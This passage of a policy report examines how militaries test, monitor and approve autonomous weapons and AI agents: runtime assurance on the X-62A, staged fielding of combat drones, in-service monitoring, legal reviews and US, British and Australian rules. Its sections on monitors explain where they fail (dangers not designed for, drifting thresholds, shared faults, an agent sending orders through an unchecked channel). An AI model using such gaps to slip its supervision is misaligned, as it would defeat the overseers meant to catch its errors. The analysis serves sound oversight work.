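| They can trace errors through the team | Plant known faults | Checks may miss a plausible falsehood |
| They can detect new abilities or goals | Monitor the team's behaviour | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

Some evidence suggests that teams of agents need their own tests. In one experiment, two models each complied with fewer than 3 percent of harmful requests, but an attacker who used them together succeeded 43 percent of the time. The attacker combined the models for a harmful purpose, so the figure doesn't apply directly to a command system. A separate review found that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

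None of the ten claims covers whether a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues did not assess this because it requires experiments with people, which their review did not include. Testers also can't judge whether an operator relies on a system appropriately until they know how well it performs. The omission is reasonable for one study but leaves a large gap for anyone relying on that study, since armed forces promise human oversight as well as testing. A high approval rate doesn't show that operators can supervise the system, because they may have stopped checking.

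### Narrow operating envelopes

The simplest remedy is to use the system only where the evidence applies. Developers of self-driving cars already declare an "operational design domain", a set of conditions such as road types, speeds and weather, and draw their tests from it. An air force could likewise approve the vision system only for desert. Its tests would then again support the claim that it is right 98 percent of the time there, but not any claim about its accuracy against an enemy who uses new camouflage.

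For an agent, the limits can depend on the effects of its actions. In another of the study's scenarios, an agent recommends moving units. One proposal transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might put both in one class, "reassign a unit", and sample only the first. An envelope that excludes units protecting an attack would make the test results for maintenance units more useful, but would not show that the agent moves those units wisely.

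### Runtime assurance and the X-62A

Runtime assurance pairs a complex controller with a simpler monitor that engineers can verify. The monitor compares the system's state with set limits and takes over, or hands control to a person, before the system crosses them. F-16s already have protection of this kind, software that rolls the wings level and pulls up if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

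The US Air Force used this approach to fly learned controllers on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called the AI agents "completely unproven robots" but rated every test flight as no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

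In December 2022, AI agents flew the X-62A on 12 test flights against simulated opponents, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. An official said the safety trips let the team update an agent and fly it again within hours. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran one of the two programmes involved, found some differences between the flights and the simulations but no major problems.

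Simulation was misleading in at least one way. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in simulations that did not penalise manoeuvres that would break the aircraft. Engineers added structural limits before the live flights. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. It started defensively, gradually took the offensive and often came within 2,000 feet of the F-16, but the results are classified.

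Edwards AFB stated that the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the automatic safety trips intervened. The system also changed during testing. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety trips had stayed the same, so their long record still applied. Runtime assurance can therefore support a safety claim even when there is little evidence about the controller it supervises.

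Handing the aircraft to a pilot is abrupt, and an uncrewed aircraft has nobody aboard to take over. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler automatic method on the X-62A. Their software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level escape turn now, and calculates the smallest safety margin, h, along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

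command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × escape command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the software intervenes. If β is 1, the escape turn gets about 5 percent of the control when h is 3, 37 percent when h is 1, and all of it when h reaches zero.

In September 2024 a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft completed all 14 planned tests over five flights without crossing the altitude or position limits, but it exceeded the g-limits by fractions of a g. Fourteen successes alone would demonstrate only about 89 percent reliability at 80 percent confidence, even if the tests were a random sample. Most of the case rests on a mathematical proof about a simplified model that treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind. The small overshoots occurred because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the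 model assumed.

Some flights also lost speed rapidly, and the software had no limit to prevent this. A monitor protects only against the dangers its designers built it to handle. The lead author runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would be valuable.

A pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute for an AI, but the proof also assumes that commands do not jump abruptly as the aircraft's state changes, which engineers would have to confirm for each AI controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes an earlier simulation in which related software supervised a neural network flying a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft and, after tuning, kept the X-62A within its limits.

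Similar checks can supervise an agent that works only in software. For example, a program can block any order that would move a protected unit without an officer's approval. Evaluators can then claim again that the agent won't move those units without approval, provided it can't send the orders through another channel. The check does not ensure that the rest of the agent's plan is sound.

The same limit applies to weapons. An aircraft's altitude is easy to measure, and level flight is usually safe. But no simple instrument can detect whether a truck is carrying soldiers or refugees, and there is no safe state to return to after a missile hits the wrong truck.

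The X-62A flights also did not reproduce wartime conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for planned tests, assumed preplanned scenarios and no adversary. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft still did not have real-world sensors or face contested surroundings and uncooperative opponents.

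### Staged fielding and the combat drones of 2025 and 2026

Staged fielding means giving a system a small role first and expanding it as evidence accumulates. The US Air Force is doing something like this with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly with crewed fighters. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. Anduril's YFQ-44A followed that October and used semi-autonomous control from its first test flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril’s drone wingman begins flight tests*).

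The next tests added mission software. In February 2026 a YFQ-42A flew for more than four hours with software from another company, Collins Aerospace, while a person on the ground sent it mission-level commands. Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, attributes this account to General Atomics.

On 6 April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the accident to an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, and that flights resumed after software changes. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* reports that the autopilot was newly designed. A runtime assurance monitor that relies on the same autopilot, or the same wrong weight, could fail along with it, so the basic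 flight software needs its own evidence.

Later tests came closer to military use. In July an experimental unit flew several YFQ-44A sorties during a multi-day exercise and practised refuelling the aircraft and loading inert missiles. Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that operational testers collected data. In October an F-22 pilot gave one of the drones broad instructions, which its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* adds that both manufacturers had received production contracts in June and that the Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

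In November several of the drones, running Shield AI's Hivemind software, flew in formation for the first time and practised tactics for fighting beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026). Stassis then reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026) that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal bay at a digital target.

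These flights give direct evidence about things the X-62A tests couldn't show, such as how uncrewed jets fly together, how ground crews prepare them and whether a missile leaves the bay cleanly. The missile shot is much weaker evidence about fighting a real opponent, because a digital target can't hide or jam a radar.

Introducing a system in stages lets testers again make claims about conditions it has already met. If one version flies 50 sorties without a serious failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its serious failure rate in similar sorties is below about 6 percent. That record comes from one version, so holding the software fixed during each stage makes the evidence clearer but delays improvements. Even a long peacetime stage does little to test how the system would perform against a capable enemy.

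### Monitoring in service

Monitoring can reveal when a system no longer behaves as it did in testing. Testers first run the agent many times on the same tasks, with the same starting memory, to measure its normal variation. If the naval agent consults allied reports in 18 to 26 of every 30 similar cases in testing, but in only 5 of 30 at sea, someone should investigate.

The change may be harmless. The allied network could be down, or the agent could have learned correctly that its reports arrive late. Richard and colleagues note that sensible reprioritisation and a misunderstanding of the commander's intent can look identical from outside. With monitoring, testers can again claim that they would notice a change, but they need logs and experiments to explain it.

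One useful method is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system and run it on a sample of the live inputs. If the fielded agent calls a vessel a trawler and the frozen copy calls it unknown, the agent's memory may explain the difference. This comparison does not reveal faults that both versions share. A vision system trained in the desert would make the same mistakes in the jungle as its frozen copy, so their answers would agree.

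Richard and colleagues cite a study in which monitors with adjustable thresholds detected four kinds of unusual agent behaviour faster than monitors with fixed thresholds. But a threshold that keeps adjusting can shift along with slow deterioration and fail to flag it, so they recommend keeping a fixed reference as well. Nobody has yet validated these methods for military command.

### Evidence with an expiry date

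Richard and colleagues propose that evidence about agents should expire under defined conditions, and that the remaining uncertainty should have a named owner. The responsible authority would then have to keep deciding whether to field a system.

The naval agent's test results might expire after 30 days of accumulated memory, when a new ally's system connects, or when monitoring detects a large change in behaviour. The navy could then repeat selected tests with the agent's current memory, or restore the agent to a previously tested state. For planned updates, Richard and colleagues point to medical devices, whose makers can get a limited range of modifications approved in advance. Part of the old evidence would still be valid after an update within that range.

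Expiry dates stop people from relying on an old test result indefinitely, but they don't provide a new one. The dates are also hard to set. Air forces know from long experience how quickly pilots lose skills, but they have no comparable experience with agents, and Richard and colleagues list the right threshold for retesting as an unsolved problem. A cautious navy would begin with short expiry periods and extend them only if repeated tests kept giving the same results.

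The Navy's lapsed certificates before the 2017 collisions show that an expiry date alone is not enough. The agent should automatically lose some permissions when its evidence expires. For example, it could still display sensor reports but no longer choose where the patrol aircraft looks. The crew would have to practise working that way beforehand, or the commander would be under great pressure to extend the date.

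## Permission to field: rules, legal reviews and how far they are followed

A fielding decision is a decision to put a system into service, or to keep it there after its test evidence has expired. The authority making it weighs the evidence about the system against the need for it and accepts the remaining risk. A certifier compares the system with a standard, but the fielding authority must also compare it with the alternatives, including going without. An air force may leave a certified aircraft in storage because it has no use for it, and a garrison under attack may have good reason to use a weapon that hasn't finished its tests.

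Suppose 20 enemy drones attack an air base each month, and the base's guns stop 70 percent of them. A new autonomous gun stops 90 percent in tests, so it would stop about four more drones a month. It also fired at none of the 600 friendly aircraft that testers flew past it, which gives 95 percent confidence that it would fire at fewer than one in 200. But the base has 400 friendly flights a month, so the gun could still average nearly two mistaken shots a month. Three more months of testing would reduce this uncertainty, but in that time about 12 drones would get through that the new gun would have stopped. The commander could also switch the gun off whenever friendly aircraft are near, which would remove most of the risk to them and keep some of the benefit.

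### Legal review of new weapons

Military need cannot justify fielding a weapon that is illegal for anyone to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia have ratified the protocol. The United States hasn't, but the Pentagon reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy.

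Lawyers reviewing a new weapon ask whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target. For a new artillery shell, they can answer mostly from its accuracy and the injuries it causes, because a gunner chooses where to aim. An autonomous weapon selects some of its own targets, so the lawyers also need to know how often it selects the wrong ones.

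An overall test score doesn't show how often a weapon will mistake civilians for targets. Suppose an anti-ship drone makes no mistakes in 300 test encounters, 270 with warships and 30 with civilian ships, which the law protects. The total suggests an error rate below 1 percent, but for civilian ships the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 10 percent.

Because the review covers "some or all circumstances", lawyers can approve the drone for the open ocean but not for a busy strait. They then need test results for each setting and evidence of what the drone does if it loses its radio link or a ferry crosses its path. They also need to know what its operators can do about a mistake. The UK Ministry of Defence's rules on military AI, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), require project teams to analyse which tasks fall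 to people and which to the AI, partly to supply evidence for legal reviews.

Lawyers who see a design early can still get it changed, but testers have little data at that stage. The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to seek legal advice at the earliest opportunity and to establish which stages need a review, so a system can have more than one. A learning system probably needs another review after any retraining that affects what it attacks, since the old error rates no longer apply. After a favourable review, a commander who sends a drone to attack must still judge whether the target is military and whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive, because the review doesn't make a particular attack lawful.

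### What three states require

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing, retesting after changes and operator training. With some exceptions, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

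The British and Australian rules cover AI more broadly:

| | United States | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Autonomy in weapons | Most defence AI, including planning aids and personnel software | All defence AI, except in the signals intelligence agency, which has its own rules |
| Testing | Verification, validation and realistic trials | Tests throughout the operating envelope, at its edges and outside it | Robust testing in proportion to risk |
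| After a change | Retest | Retest old behaviour as well as new | Continuing assurance, with no specific rule on retesting |
| Operators | Training | Training that helps users judge when to trust the system | Training in proportion to risk |
| Accepting the risk | Senior officials review the weapon | More senior approval for higher risk, up to ministers | A named officer for each stage of the system's life |

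An American directive written for weapons may not cover an AI agent that fires nothing, such as one that maintains a naval task group's picture of nearby ships. The British rules, however, explicitly include decision aids and warn that a believable wrong answer can mislead the person who reads it.

Britain is also the most specific about evidence. A team separate from the developers should check a learning system with data that the developers did not use. Testers must show that the system behaves safely in conditions outside its operating envelope. After retraining, they must check that it can still do what it could do before. On paper, these requirements address several of the problems with learning systems.

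However, the British method of deciding who approves a project can underestimate risk, because it rates the risk that would remain if every safeguard were in place and working as intended. Suppose a targeting aid mislabels 50 vehicles in 1,000, and an operator is supposed to catch 90 percent of the mistakes. The rating would assume that five mistakes remain. If the operator actually catches 20 percent, 40 remain, and an official too junior for that level of risk may have approved the project. Testers should therefore measure how well people and machine work together before anyone assigns the rating.

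The ministry concedes that engineers often cannot trace learned behaviour to detailed requirements or explain a particular decision in terms a person would understand, so it relies on testing to establish the overall risk. It also lets a project depart from requirements it cannot meet, provided someone assesses and manages the added risk. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the technology is so varied, but the requirements a project finds hardest to meet may be the ones its users most need.

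Australia's policy settings of March 2026 are much shorter and focus on who is accountable for a system. Each system has an Accountable Officer, and the role changes hands as the system moves through its life, for example from acquisition into service. Officers must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and pass this information on before they hand over responsibility. They remain fully accountable for work they delegate. If officers follow these rules, a commander who takes over a drone will be told, for example, that heavy rain interferes with its sensor. The settings give much less detail about the testing needed to find such a fault.

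None of the three sets a general limit on how often a weapon may choose the wrong target. Sanders found no such limit in Australia's 2019 system of control either. Britain comes closest, because it requires each project to define its own performance targets and show that it meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.

### Unfinished changes in Washington

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy. The deadline passed in September, so the 2023 requirements described above may have changed. The central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was apparently still in use in October, when Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology called it the department's term in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*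 (2026).

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the definitions need updating because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. If a developer can call a weapon semi-autonomous because an operator approves a group of targets beforehand, the senior reviewers may never see it.

American targeting doctrine has moved towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, describes a version the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisages systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements could both be true, since the doctrine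 describes the future and the official was describing the present. The doctrine says that relying on AI requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

Some members of Congress want to put the rules into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would codify the directive's review process and add criteria for testing. Under the draft, as the Arms Control Association describes it:

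- operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets
- the Pentagon's operational testing office must ensure that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts
- the department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses
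- no AI may decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

The targeting records would be especially useful, because investigators could use them to tell a faulty sensor from a badly chosen target list. The requirement for intervention is harder to apply because an enemy may jam the radio link. Lawmakers would need to say whether the rule forbids weapons that keep operating without a link or only requires a stop button that works while the link is up. The testing office would also have more work, though it has already lost staff and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

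O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added one of the provisions on human authority over lethal force. Much of the rest follows a proposal by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so these provisions were not yet law. If Congress drops them, they may well return. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Reed is in line to chair the committee after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

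### What auditors found in ten projects

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, provides some evidence of how far the Pentagon follows its existing guidance on what it calls Responsible AI. In 2021 the department set out six tenets for this work, including governance, requirements and testing. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 efforts, and by April 2026 the department had yet to finish 29 of them.

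In the summer of 2025 the auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. The projects included tools for recognising targets and processing surveillance. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the fullest counts of the answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in operational use? | Six had, four had not |
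| Did the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four said that none did |
| Would anyone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Had the office taken any step to apply the governance tenet? | All ten had |

The six offices that identified risks may have been doing their job. Any system used in war has operational risks, so the four offices that found none are more worrying, unless their projects were too new for anyone to have checked. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

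The answers on requirements may have the most lasting effect. If a targeting tool isn't required to record its decisions, it can pass verification without doing so. An office that doesn't yet know whether it will monitor a system may also miss the chance to measure the system's normal behaviour before deployment.

GAO cautioned against using ten projects to judge how common these problems are. The department had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was higher. Even if the ten had been a random sample, three uncertain answers would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent across all projects. The survey also predates the department's January 2026 strategy of becoming an "AI-first" force, so it does not cover any later changes in practice.

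Czyz pointed out that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction. A project office can therefore depart from them without breaking a formal rule. The department thus relies more on people who can explain the tenets and persuade others to use them, and it has few such people. The division responsible for the work had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the department restructured its parent office. That office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025 and now sits one level lower.

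Each part of the department does most of the work itself and has its own lead for responsible AI, so the figure of three people for 378 projects overstates the problem. The centre mainly helps the parts learn from one another. A council for this purpose did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, while the division worked on guidance for generative AI, among other things. Officials from four parts of the department told the auditors that collaboration could have helped with problems they met during the gap. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October, eight days after the report came out.

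### The case for moving faster

In a speech in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

There is a serious argument behind this, because delay can kill people too, as it does at the imaginary air base, although records of the harm done by testing rarely include those deaths. Test evidence also goes out of date. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a year-long test may show only that a drone would have worked against earlier jamming. When a cheap reconnaissance drone fails over empty ground, the army loses little except the drone.

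GAO doesn't oppose speed either. In December 2025 it advised the Pentagon on faster testing, and it argued in its October report that responsible development helps troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. Soldiers who know a tool's limits have less reason to avoid using it.

The Pentagon's largest attempt to move faster is Project Agincourt, which is setting up a single command for the military's scattered drone efforts. In July 2026 Hegseth created a post for a manager of uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*), and on 30 September he announced the new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project aims to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command working by 1 October. None of the milestones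 Vincent reports concerns testing.

Congress may not support AUTOWARCOM in the defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The project's leaders wrote that without new legislation, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers to the command. That would save time, but the details of who answers for which decision would depend on the secretary's orders, which are easier to change than a law.

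The project's plan is to expand the systems that perform well in exercises and combat. A drone that impresses a committee but fails in the field would lose its funding, and a small company with a better design could win orders without years of paperwork. Soldiers would also have more influence over what they have to use, as Plummer wants.

A competition of this kind tends to reward luck, though. If 20 drone designs each succeed 70 percent of the time, and each flies ten sorties in an exercise, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one will succeed nine or ten times. The organisers would probably choose that design, order thousands and find that they succeed less often than the winner did in the exercise. To avoid this, the organisers can fly the winner again in new trials before placing the large order, and count only the new results. This might take a few weeks, which a year-long project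 has time for.

Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, the 1415 battle in which English archers defeated a larger French army, and called the longbow a new technology. But English armies had already won with it at Crécy in 1346, so by Agincourt they had nearly 70 years of evidence about the weapon and the people who used it.

### What combat can validate

Combat exposes autonomous systems to a capable enemy who is really trying to defeat them, which tests usually do not. It can show whether a drone can navigate under jamming, whether tired crews can launch it and whether spare parts arrive. An army that learns these things in the first week of a war and acts on them will probably do better than one that waits for a perfect report.

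Combat reports are a poor way to measure how often a weapon works, because they often leave out failures. Suppose an army launches 100 attack drones. Sixty send back video of their final approach, and 54 of those hit their targets. The success rate looks like 90 percent, but the outcome of the other 40 is unknown, so the true rate could be anywhere from 54 to 94 percent. It is probably below 90, because jamming that makes a drone miss may also cut off its video. Wartime reports on the Mark 14 torpedo were similarly unreliable.

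People can also draw the wrong lesson from success in combat, as they did with the Patriot's automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War. That experience was little guide to 2003, when the skies were full of friendly aircraft.

Mistakes that harm civilians are the hardest to count. If a drone hits a house far behind enemy lines, its operators may never learn who was inside. A weapon's combat record could therefore look excellent even though nobody has measured the error that matters most to a legal review. Commanders can partly fill this gap by sending another aircraft to inspect a sample of targets afterwards and by checking reports from residents and aid groups, but a unit in the middle of a battle may not spare the effort.

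The Senate's proposed repository would help with the failures that troops do notice. A single near miss is weak evidence of a fault, but five similar ones from different units could reveal the fault before it kills anyone. People would have to feel safe reporting their own mistakes, and the drones would need to record enough for engineers to find the cause. Data recorders on Israeli Patriots, for example, revealed the effects of the clock error.

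Until that evidence accumulates, the risk falls mostly on people who did not decide to field the weapon. An official who formally accepts the risk of a new weapon may face an inquiry if it goes wrong, but the crew beside the launcher, the allied pilot overhead and the family near the target may be killed. Crews at least know that the weapon is there and may have trained with it, while the family has had no warning and cannot refuse the risk.

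This is a reason to choose the first combat uses carefully. A force in a hurry could begin with drones that search for mines or carry supplies, and then allow attacks on warships far from civilian traffic, where a mistake would mostly mean losing its own equipment. British aviation rules often require a more senior officer to decide on a risk of death to the public than on the same risk to staff. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would let a unit try out a supply drone on its own authority but require a much more senior commander to approve the first attack near a town.
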